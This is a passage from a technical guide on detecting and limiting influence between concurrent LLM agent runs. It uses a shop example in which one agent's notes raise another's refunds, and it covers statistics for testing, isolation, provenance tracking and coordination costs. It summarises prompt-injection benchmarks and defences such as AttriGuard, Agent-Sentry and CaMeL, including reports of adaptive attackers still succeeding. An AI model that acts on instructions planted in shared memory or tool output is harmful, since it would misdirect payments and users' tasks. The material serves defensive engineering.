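In one pair, stray symbols in a spreadsheet lengthened the run from 3 steps to 9, but the answer stayed the same. In another, a watermark on an image left the steps unchanged, but the agents omitted some of the fractions they were supposed to list. A team that compared only logs would flag the first pair and miss the second.

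Some of the changed sequences may be ordinary variation. When Mazhar and colleagues repeated clean runs of 20 tasks, most pairs had identical sequences, but at least a quarter differed in about 12% or more of their steps. They also corrupted the data within a single workflow, so the percentages don't predict how often one run changes another. Logs are still useful after a refund has changed, because the first step where two runs differ suggests where to look.

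A badly chosen measure can also produce a false alarm. Pandey and colleagues initially found a statistically significant leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it persisted when they changed the random seed. They then read the raw outputs and saw that both conditions offered the same slots. Their software had been counting a word that appeared more often in one condition because of differences in phrasing.

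### The rerun floor and changes that cancel out

Two runs of B alone may give different refunds. The rerun floor is the share of orders on which two such runs differ. If B's refunds differ on 10% of orders when A runs alongside it, that is evidence of influence when the floor is 4%, but not when the floor is also 10%.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) uses this comparison in TARE, a method for checking security test results. The paper studies *content-free state*, the details of a test that should not affect its result. One such detail is Python's hash seed, a number that can change the order in which a program lists the members of a set. Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests whether agents follow planted instructions, puts the names of an agent's tools through a Python set, so the seed determines where the attacker's tool appears in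 the agent's list.

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on 400 ASB cases, using a server that handled one request at a time. Repeating a run with the same seed gave the same verdict on whether each attack had succeeded, so the noise floor was zero. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts but moved its attack success rate by at most 5 percentage points, because attacks that began to succeed were largely offset by others that began to fail. For Gemma-3-27B, 7.0% of verdicts differed between two seeds, but the success rate was 8.2% with both.

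The same could happen with refunds. If A's notes raise refunds for kettles and lower them for toasters, the average refund may not change. The shop should therefore count changes order by order, as TARE does.

TARE's experiments varied benchmark settings, such as seeds and tool orders, and did not test one agent beside another. The statistics still apply, because a neighbouring run, like a seed, shouldn't change the result. But the 17% does not measure how often neighbours change each other's effects.

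The noise floor can be much higher on ordinary servers. When the server handled several requests together, rerunning with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3% of verdicts for four of the agents. Through commercial services, identical reruns changed 13.8% of verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, and Bounite and Iklassov could not separate the seed's effect from this variation. In another benchmark, 116 of 397 verdicts differed between two copies of a server with identical settings. The shop should therefore run all four conditions on one server and shuffle their order.

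The change rate can also miss a real effect. Suppose B alone refunds the full price of a kettle half the time. Two runs of B alone then disagree 50% of the time. If A's note makes B refund the full price every time, a run with A and a run without A still disagree 50% of the time. To detect this effect, the shop has to repeat each order several times under each condition and compare how often B refunds each amount.

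Crashed runs need their own category. ASB counts a crashed run as a failed attack, so when a server rejected all 400 requests, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. TARE marks such cases as inconclusive. In the shop's test, a crashed run shouldn't count as a refund of $0, but if crashes are more common when A is also running, that is a sign of A's influence.

### How many runs the test needs

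Suppose the floor is 4% and the shop wants to detect a change rate of 10% beside A. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of runs for each condition is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *z*₁ = 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With these numbers,

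*n* = 2.80² × (0.0384 + 0.0900) / 0.0036 ≈ 280.

The four conditions and the reference therefore need 5 × 280 = 1,400 runs. The formula assumes independent samples, but every condition here uses the same orders, so a test that compares the conditions order by order will usually need somewhat fewer runs.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 per condition. A higher floor also raises the number of runs needed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash's floor of 13.8%, detecting the same 6-point increase would take about 610 per condition.

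Testing many resources increases the risk of a false alarm. If the shop tests ten resources at the 5% level each and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to test each at 0.5%, which raises *z*₁ to 2.81 and *n* to about 475. Testing ten resources against one baseline then takes 11 × 475 = 5,225 runs instead of 3,080, not counting the reference runs. Bounite and Iklassov use Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

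Repeating the whole set of cases helps when most changes go in one direction. One of ASB's defences repeats the user's task after every tool result. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another, too little to distinguish from the effect of the seed. Bounite and Iklassov then ran the cases under eight random tool orders, each with and without the defence. The attack success rate was lower with the defence all eight times, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence had no effect, eight differences in the same direction would occur with probability 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. Adjusted for testing two agents, the p-value was 0.016.

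### Separating one resource at a time

Once the shop knows that A affects B, it can give A a private copy of one resource, leave the others shared and repeat the *real A* condition. If the change rate falls from 10% to 4% when A has its own memory store, the influence passes through that store. A private copy is better than switching the resource off, because B might behave differently without any memory, whatever A does.

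Bounite and Iklassov traced the effect of the hash seed in a similar way. They made 20,770 comparisons of one case under two seeds. The verdict changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons where the tool order differed, and in none of the 5,439 where it happened to be the same. They then replaced the set with a tool order that didn't depend on the seed. After that, changing the seed altered no verdicts, whereas before it had altered between 7 and 59 out of 400, depending on the agent.

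This method can fail if the influence has two routes. If A's note reaches B through both the memory summary and a vector search, separating either one alone may leave the change rate at 10%. The shop should therefore also start with everything separate and share one resource at a time. That would reveal each route that works by itself, but it would miss an influence that needs two shared resources at once.

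If the change rate stays above the floor even when A has private copies of every listed resource, the influence must pass through something not on the list. The shop can then go back to the matrix and look for it.

### Replaying part of a run

Rerunning B from the beginning is expensive, and small differences in its early steps can add to the noise. An alternative is to replay only the step of interest. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, use such replays to stop prompt injections while an agent is working. Before each tool call, AttriGuard does the following:

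1. It keeps the agent's past actions exactly as they were.
2. It has a language model rewrite everything that the tools returned, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says so.
3. It asks the agent's model to choose the next call again.
4. It allows the original call if the model chooses the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

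He et al. hold the past actions fixed in AttriGuard because two freely running copies diverge for harmless reasons, and their calls then no longer correspond. Even so, Llama-3.3-70B was erratic on travel tasks that needed up to 18 calls. AttriGuard blocked some legitimate calls on these tasks, and the completion rate fell by roughly 20%. It stopped every attack of four standard types, but it made the agent take about three times as long. Attackers who adapted to it succeeded in 7% to 10% of cases.

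AttriGuard would probably miss the kettle refund. It removes the force of instructions but keeps the facts, so the rewritten note would still mention that the kettles fail. The shop would have to replace the note with neutral text.

Fixing B's past actions can also hide influence. Suppose the note leads B to look up the supplier's fault history at step 3, and B refunds $180 at step 5 because of that history. If the shop replays only step 5 without the note, the fault history is still in the prompt and B refunds $180 again.

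*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a compromise in which a tester changes one event and reruns everything after it. *ExpGuard* (2026) applies this to stored experience that agents reuse. It replays a run from the same checkpoint with the original experience and with a neutralised version, then compares the outcomes. The shop could save B's state just before B loads the summary and continue from there many times with each version of the note. This would avoid rerunning the earlier steps and remove their randomness, but it would miss any influence that reached B before the checkpoint.

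### If the test finds no difference

A may affect B even when the test finds no significant difference. Suppose refunds change in about 4% of cases both when B runs alone and when it runs beside A, with 280 runs in each condition. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about −3.2 to +3.2 points. If B handles 10,000 complaints a month, A could be changing as many as 320 refunds a month. If the true rate beside A were 7%, a test of this size would detect the increase only about a third of the time.

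Finding no effect in a set of runs only puts an upper limit on how often the effect occurs. Pandey and colleagues found no leaks in 80 scheduling tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the true rate is at most 3.7% at 95% confidence. With no changes in 280 runs, the limit would be about 1.1%. The shop should report such limits instead of saying that the runs are independent.

These limits apply only to conditions like those tested. A different model, a busier server or a cleverly worded note could still change refunds. In TARE's experiments, using three to six seeds instead of two revealed 1.5 to 2.3 times as many seed-dependent verdicts, so testing several versions of A's note would probably reveal more influence.

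### Removing the influence by running B twice

In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens (2010) run a program once for each security level, such as public and secret, to prevent influence rather than measure it. Each execution receives the inputs at or below its own level and default values in place of the rest. Each output can come only from the execution at that output's level. The execution that produces public outputs never receives secret inputs, so those outputs can't depend on them.

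In the shop example, B would run twice. The first run would see the order and the recall flag but an empty memory summary, and only this run could pay refunds. The second run would also see the summary and could write internal reports. The customer would get $40 whatever A had written. If the second run would have refunded $180, the shop would also learn that A's notes may affect B's refunds, although a single difference could be ordinary variation.

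Devriese and Piessens prove two results for a simple deterministic language. Their method makes every program noninterfering, and a program that was already noninterfering produces the same outputs as before if it finishes. The first result carries over only in part to language models, because A can still affect the paying execution through the load on a shared model server, even though that execution can't read A's notes. The second doesn't carry over directly, because a language model may choose differently each time.

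The two executions of B can also affect each other's timing. Devriese and Piessens prevent this by never making a lower-level execution wait for a higher-level one. The paying execution would therefore need priority on the model server, or a server of its own.

The shop might still want some facts from the notes to affect refunds, such as the number of reported faults. *Secure Multi-Execution*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, extends the method to *declassification*, the deliberate release of selected information. The execution that pays refunds could then receive the fault count through a declared channel, without the rest of the summary.

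## What tracking and separation cost, and how to choose

The shop can track influence between its runs or separate them to reduce that influence. Tracking requires storage, extra model calls, engineering work and time for label checks. Separation slows the runs and leads them to duplicate work, and it can deprive a run of useful information.

### How long the checks take

Label operations are fast because ordinary software does them. In MemLineage, the memory system that signs each entry and lists its parent entries, Ouyang and Hou measured 82 microseconds for a verified read, nearly all of which went to checking the signature. A check that calls a language model takes thousands of times longer. The table gives published times for four systems from earlier sections.

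| System | Time | What the time covers | Hardware or model | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou | 82 µs | One verified memory read | One processor core | 200 repetitions, no language model |
| ARM, Chinaei | Under 1 ms | All policy checks, including a graph search | Apple M4 Pro | Three hand-built attacks, no language model |
| *Agent-Sentry* | 0.073 s | All checks in one task, with two consequential calls on average | Qwen 3.5-35B on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 cards | Its own benchmark of recorded tasks |
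| NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues | 0.25 s | An audit after the run has ended | GPT-4.1 mini | The 400 TaintBench scenarios |

These times cover different amounts of work (a memory read, a policy check, a whole task and an audit), so they shouldn't be used to rank the systems. The two fastest entries involve no model call. Agent-Sentry's average is low because its judge, a language model that checks whether an action fits the user's request, handles only 3.1% of decisions, at 1.2 seconds each. The 0.073 seconds also leaves out the time the agent needs to write out a source for every argument. NeuroTaint's audit doesn't delay the agent, but it can't stop a payment either. None of the four tests measured how long it takes to trace influence between runs across databases, memory and files, which is what the shop needs to do.

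*Agent-Sentry* also includes a fairer comparison of three defences on tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark. Agent-Sentry took 4.30 seconds per task and Progent, which applies hand-written rules, took 4.26. CaMeL, which separates a planning model from the part that handles untrusted data, took 26.60. These times seem to include the agent's own work. CaMeL blocked the most attacks (99.3%) but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks, compared with 93.7% for Progent, so its low completion rate was probably a bigger drawback than the delay.

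Delay also depends on how often a system has to interpret the task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call in three stages. The first checks whether the tool suits the task, the second whether each argument has a source in the conversation, and the third whether the request has only one reasonable reading. If each stage took as long as Agent-Sentry's judge, together they would delay every call by 3.6 seconds. But compared with a single model judge, they cut the error rate on misaligned actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another.

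*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does more of the work before the run starts. It turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and the acceptable sources for each argument. Fixed rules then check every proposed effect against the contract. TraceGrant therefore interprets the request once per run instead of once per call, which should suit long runs.

### A budget for forty tool calls

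Suppose one of B's runs makes 40 tool calls, and its model takes 3 seconds to choose each one, or two minutes altogether. The measured times for MemLineage and Agent-Sentry would add the following:

| Check | Calculation | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verified memory read per call | 40 × 82 µs | 3.3 ms | 0.003% |
| Judge on 3.1% of calls | 40 × 0.031 × 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 1.2% |
| Judge on 31% of calls | 40 × 0.31 × 1.2 s | 14.9 s | 12% |
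| Judge on every call | 40 × 1.2 s | 48 s | 40% |

The 3.1% comes from the version of Agent-Sentry that sorts calls with a trained classifier, and the 31% from a version that uses fixed rules. With the classifier, 15% of the decisions of the benchmark's shopping agent went to the judge. That rate would add 7.2 seconds here and may be a better guide for an online shop.

The 1.5 seconds is an average. If each call independently has a 3.1% chance of going to the judge, about 28% of runs never wait for it, and one in eight waits at least three times. The percentages refer only to calls that can change something. If 10 of B's 40 calls can change something, judging all 10 takes 12 seconds.

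Judging every action doesn't clearly work better than judging only a few. With a carefully tuned prompt, Agent-Sentry's judge alone allowed 98.0% of legitimate tasks and blocked 95.4% of attacks. The full system, which rarely used the judge, allowed 96.4% and blocked 96.8%. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone allowed only 82.0% and blocked 75.5%.

Token use depends on how much the judge reads. Cai and colleagues report that NeuroTaint's questions about what the agent would otherwise have done average 457 tokens, so forty questions use about 18,000. If B processes forty prompts averaging 10,000 tokens, it uses 400,000, and the questions add less than 5%. A judge that reads B's whole conversation each time would roughly double the total.

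Refusals also cause extra model calls. In six banking tests with a live model, Ouyang and Hou had MemLineage remove the suspect text and ask the agent to try again. The agent often repeated the blocked request, and MemLineage refused an average of 5.17 calls per test. When MemLineage instead replaced the suspect argument with an authorised value, it refused an average of 0.33. At 3 seconds per attempt, 5.17 refusals waste about 16 seconds, slightly more time than using the judge on 31% of calls takes.

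Testing a suspected path costs far more than any of these checks. The previous section's test of one neighbour takes 1,400 runs of 40 calls each, which comes to 56,000 model calls, or about 47 hours of model time. The shop can do many of the runs at once, but it still pays for every call.

### How the record grows

Based on its record format, MemLineage should need roughly 250 bytes per entry in addition to the text. These bytes hold an identifier, a writer, a trust level, two hashes, a timestamp, a random number and a signature. Each parent and its weight add about 25 more.

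Under the cautious rule, every write lists all the versions the run has read so far. If each of B's 40 calls reads one new version and writes one, the lists contain 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 parents, and the records take about 31 kilobytes. A thousand such runs a day produce 31 megabytes, or 11 gigabytes a year. But if a run makes 400 calls, the lists contain 80,200 parents and the records take 2.1 megabytes, nearly 70 times as much as for 40 calls.

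The shop can avoid this by giving B's context its own version number. Each read creates a new context version that lists two parents, the previous version and the item B just read. A write then needs only one parent, the current context version. The records grow in proportion to the length of the run, from about 23 kilobytes for 40 calls to about 230 kilobytes for 400, and a search still finds the same influences.

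Writing out labels in full can use even more space. At 16 bytes per name, the 30,000 names that the memory summary's label collects in a month take 480 kilobytes, probably more than the summary itself. If the memory service saves a new version of the summary after each of the day's 1,000 notes, the labels alone take 480 megabytes a day. Storing the parents and working out the names when someone needs them takes less space but makes each lookup slower.

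The shop also has to keep the texts to be able to explain an old refund. A 40-kilobyte summary with 1,000 new versions a day adds another 40 megabytes daily unless the service stores only the changes. The log never shrinks, because MemLineage keeps the hash of each entry it marks as deleted.

Two of the timings may not hold for a record of this size. Chinaei timed ARM on sessions with tens of tool calls and hundreds of data items, and warned against extrapolating to much larger histories. If the shop records three events per call, 1,000 runs a day produce 3.6 million events a month. ARM's search time grows in proportion to the size of the part of the graph it covers. At 1 millisecond per 300 events, searching the whole month would take 12 seconds, which is fine for an investigation but slow before every refund. Most searches would cover much less, but a summary derived from every note brings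 most of the month into the search.

The other doubtful timing is for the proof that an entry is in MemLineage's log. Making one took 16.4 microseconds with 16 entries and 298.7 with 256, an 18-fold increase that is roughly proportional to the number of entries. Ouyang and Hou write that the time grows with the logarithm of the log's size, but then it would only have doubled. If it keeps growing in proportion to the number of entries, a proof would take about 35 milliseconds with 30,000 entries and more than a second with a million. The 82 microseconds for a verified read can't include making such a proof, because the signature check alone takes 81. Storing the intermediate hashes should fix the slowdown on larger logs, but an operator should test this on a log of realistic size.

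### The engineering work

The tracking code can be short. Chinaei says ARM is about 910 lines of Python, although the modules he lists add up to about 1,260. Connecting it takes more effort, because ARM tracks only the tool calls that go through it and someone has to decide which fields of each tool's output to trust. The shop would have to do this for every database, memory job and tool server that its runs share.

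A learned system needs fewer hand-written rules but many examples. The benchmark in *Agent-Sentry* contains at least 5,000 legitimate runs for each agent. The classifier trained on it allowed 96.4% of legitimate tasks on that benchmark but only 64.4% on others. The fixed-rule version needs far fewer examples and allowed 79.1% on the unfamiliar tasks, but it calls the judge model ten times as often. A small team without enough training data may therefore have to pay for those extra calls.

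### Running agents one at a time, or letting them collide

*CoAgent* measures the overhead of keeping concurrent agents from interfering with each other. The researchers built ten pairs of conflicting tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containerised services. They ran each pair ten times under each of five methods, using DeepSeek V4 Flash on a 24-core server. A result counted as correct if it was serializable, meaning the two agents could have produced it by running one after the other.

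In one pair, a repair agent must find and fix services that run a faulty version of their software. A release agent must create a *canary*, a small test release, by copying the version one of those services is running. Without coordination, the repair agent lists the services before the canary exists, and the release agent copies the faulty version before the repair. Both agents report success, but the canary still has the fault.

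| Method | Average speed relative to one at a time | Average token cost relative to one at a time | Time for the canary pair | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1.0 | 31.8 s | No |
| Locking | 1.04 | Higher | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Check at the end and restart | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s | Yes |

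Across all ten pairs, only 13% of the uncoordinated trials gave a correct result.

Running agents one at a time is the simplest remedy, but the total time rises with the number of runs. At two minutes each, 1,000 runs take 33 hours, so the shop couldn't finish a day's work within 24 hours. This approach stops agents from delaying each other or acting on data that changes halfway through, but A's note would stay in the summary unless the shop also reset the shared state between runs.

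Locking keeps more of the system running but saved almost no time in these tests. Each agent locks whatever it reads or writes and holds the locks until it finishes. Agents tend to read widely at the start, so they soon block each other. On average, the pairs reached 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which each agent waits for the other. The system then has to undo one agent's work and start it again. In the canary pair, the release agent spent about 21 seconds waiting.

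The method that checks at the end lets both agents work freely, then restarts an agent if anything it read has changed. There were 0.95 restarts per trial on average. In the canary pair, the release agent lost about 32 seconds of work even though only one value in it was wrong.

### Repairing only what changed

CoAgent avoids both the waiting and the full restart. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent fixes the order in which their work should appear to have happened.
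2. Each agent reads the values that it should see at its place in that order, and its writes take effect immediately.
3. If a write changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies that agent.
4. The agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the actions that depended on it.
5. If two writes took effect in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them, using a reverse action that each tool prepared in advance.

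When the repair agent fixed the service that the canary copies, CoAgent notified the release agent, which corrected the canary with a single action. The correction took 6.4 seconds from the repair agent's write, compared with about 29 seconds for a full restart. Across all ten pairs, CoAgent's correctness was about 5 percentage points lower than when the agents ran one at a time. In five of the 100 trials, the notified agent wrongly decided that the change didn't affect its task.

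The researchers chose tasks that conflict, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work. Each test also had only two agents. Step 5 requires reversible actions. CoAgent can restore an old configuration, but a shop can't unsend an email, and a customer may have spent a refund before anyone tries to take it back.

Every tool must also declare what it reads and writes. For systems without such tools, CoAgent has a separate agent that builds them. Over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, while agents with only a command line solved 45. The agents with tools also took 20% less time and cost 14% less, including the tool-building. Some of the improvement came from information in the tools, since a tool for listing ports can prompt an agent to check them. But the tool library is also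 a shared resource, and a tool built during one run can change how every later run approaches its task, so the library needs a row in the matrix.

CoAgent's notifications are another path to record, because an agent that learns what another has written may act differently. CoAgent is designed only to ensure serializability, so it would also allow the $180 refund. The shop might use it to prevent collisions between agents that have to share live state, but not to make those agents independent.

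### Dividing, copying and withholding state

*CoAgent* also criticises two common alternatives, but doesn't time them. One is to divide write access in advance so that no two agents change the same object. This takes little work to enforce if the designers know what each agent will need to change, but it wouldn't have prevented the canary fault. The repair agent changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one, so their writes were already separate. The fault came from what the release agent read. Similarly, A's note reaches the refund even though A and B don't write to the same records.

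The other alternative gives each agent its own copy of the state and merges the copies afterwards. This works for code, where each agent can have its own folder, but not for a payment provider, which can't be copied. Merging is also difficult, because combining files line by line can produce a program that doesn't run, and a reviewer may not know why an agent made a particular change.

Copying only postpones influence unless someone controls the merge. While B works from its own copy, it can't see new notes from A, but once the shop merges A's notes, later runs will read them. B's copy must also come from a state without A's earlier notes. If the memory store holds 200 megabytes, making a full copy for each of 1,000 daily runs would write 200 gigabytes a day. A *copy-on-write* snapshot, which stores only the parts a run changes, would write much less.

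Separate networks and workspaces take time to set up, and the agents lose an easy way to exchange files. If preparing a clean workspace took 5 seconds, it would add 4% to a two-minute run. The shop should measure the setup time with its own containers, including the time to load any data that B needs.

Separation can also remove information that an agent needs. In one of their scripted tests, Ouyang and Hou withheld all stored memory from the agent. This stopped all three attacks, but the agent failed all four legitimate tasks. MemLineage stopped the same attacks and let the agent complete all four tasks. The shop should therefore try to remove A's contribution to a resource before taking the whole resource away from B.

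### A decision for each row

For each row of the resource matrix, the shop can go through these questions in order:

1. *Does the shop want A to influence B this way?* If so, it should declare the channel, with as few fields as possible and a stated purpose.
2. *Can B work without A's contribution?* If so, the shop should separate the runs at this resource when that costs less than finding and handling the influence. B may need a filtered version rather than no access.
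3. *Can the system label this influence reliably?* If so, the shop can leave the resource shared and use the label to decide which effects may go ahead. It should include the tasks lost to label creep in the cost.
4. *If none of these works, is the possible harm small enough to accept?* The shop should write down the limit, the evidence for it, who accepted it and when to test again. If the harm is too large, B must not perform that effect on its own.

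Let *N* be the number of effects per month, *p* the largest change rate that testing has not ruled out, and *L* the average loss per changed effect. The expected monthly loss is then at most *N* × *p* × *L*.

The test in the previous section could not exclude an increase of 3.2 percentage points in changed refunds. With 10,000 complaints a month, if every additional changed refund overpaid by $140, the loss would be 10,000 × 0.032 × $140 = $44,800 a month. To lower that limit to $1,000 a month, the test would have to exclude increases above about 0.07 percentage points. Even in the best case, that takes about 4,200 runs without a single change, which a model that varies on 4% of reruns won't produce.

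So testing rarely justifies accepting a path that could raise many refunds. Testing is more useful where each change costs little or a person reviews the result. If a rival supplier can write to the path, the shop should assume the rival will find wording that works, and set *p* near 1 whatever the test result.

### Applying it to the refund

Here is one reasonable set of decisions for the shop's matrix:

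| Shared attribute | Decision | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Recall flag | Declare | Keeps the existing manifest entry |
| Row lock | Accept | Limits how long A can hold a lock and logs B's waits |
| Review status | Declare | Requires a manager to approve A's changes |
| Shared files | Separate | Gives each run its own workspace |
| Container network | Separate | Gives each run its own network |
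| Tool-server filters | Separate | Starts a new session for each run |
| Supplier notes | Separate | Gives B a summary without them |
| Vector search results | Separate | Removes supplier notes before ranking |
| Refund instructions | Separate | Lets runs read them but not edit them |
| Quotas and budgets | Separate | Reserves a share for complaints |
| Error messages | Label | Records each refusal and what caused it |
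| Semantic cache | Separate | Turns it off for refund decisions |
| Prefix cache | Accept | Stops B from acting on response times |
| Request batching | Accept | Logs batch sizes and measures the rerun floor |

The supplier notes matter most, so the memory service now writes a second summary for the complaints role that leaves them out. Updating this summary 1,000 times a day would add 1,000 model calls to the 40,000 that the shop's runs already make, an increase of 2.5%. Testing whether the notes affect refunds takes 56,000 calls, as many as the second summary would use in eight weeks. It therefore makes sense to separate the summary without first proving that A's note caused the $180 refund.

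B then refunds $40 for the broken lid. The shop loses any useful information the notes might have added, and $40 may be too little if these kettles really do fail within weeks. The shop can correct this by investigating the fault and setting the recall flag, so that someone with the authority to change refunds makes the decision.

B may still need the number of reported faults to answer the customer. The shop can declare that channel but delay it until B has paid the refund. The runtime then withdraws the refund tool for the rest of the run and loads the fault count before B writes its message. The count can't change a refund that B has already paid, so the order of the steps enforces the purpose in the manifest without a second copy of B or a judge.

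Labels can still reveal mistakes on the separated resources. If a refund's label shows A's influence through anything except the recall flag or an approved review status, some separation has failed, and the payment system can hold the refund until someone has looked at it. Such holds should be rare because so few routes remain between the two roles.

Separate prefix caches slow replies, and making inference repeatable despite batching reduces throughput, so the shop accepts some variation. The $44,800 limit is too pessimistic here, because there is no reason to expect rounding differences to favour larger refunds, and an outsider would find them hard to control. The entry in the risk record might read: "A's traffic may change the timing of B's refunds and occasionally the amount. Tests with 280 runs per condition found no difference but could not exclude an increase of 3.2 percentage points.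 A person reviews refunds above $100. The test needs repeating after any change of model, server or typical load."
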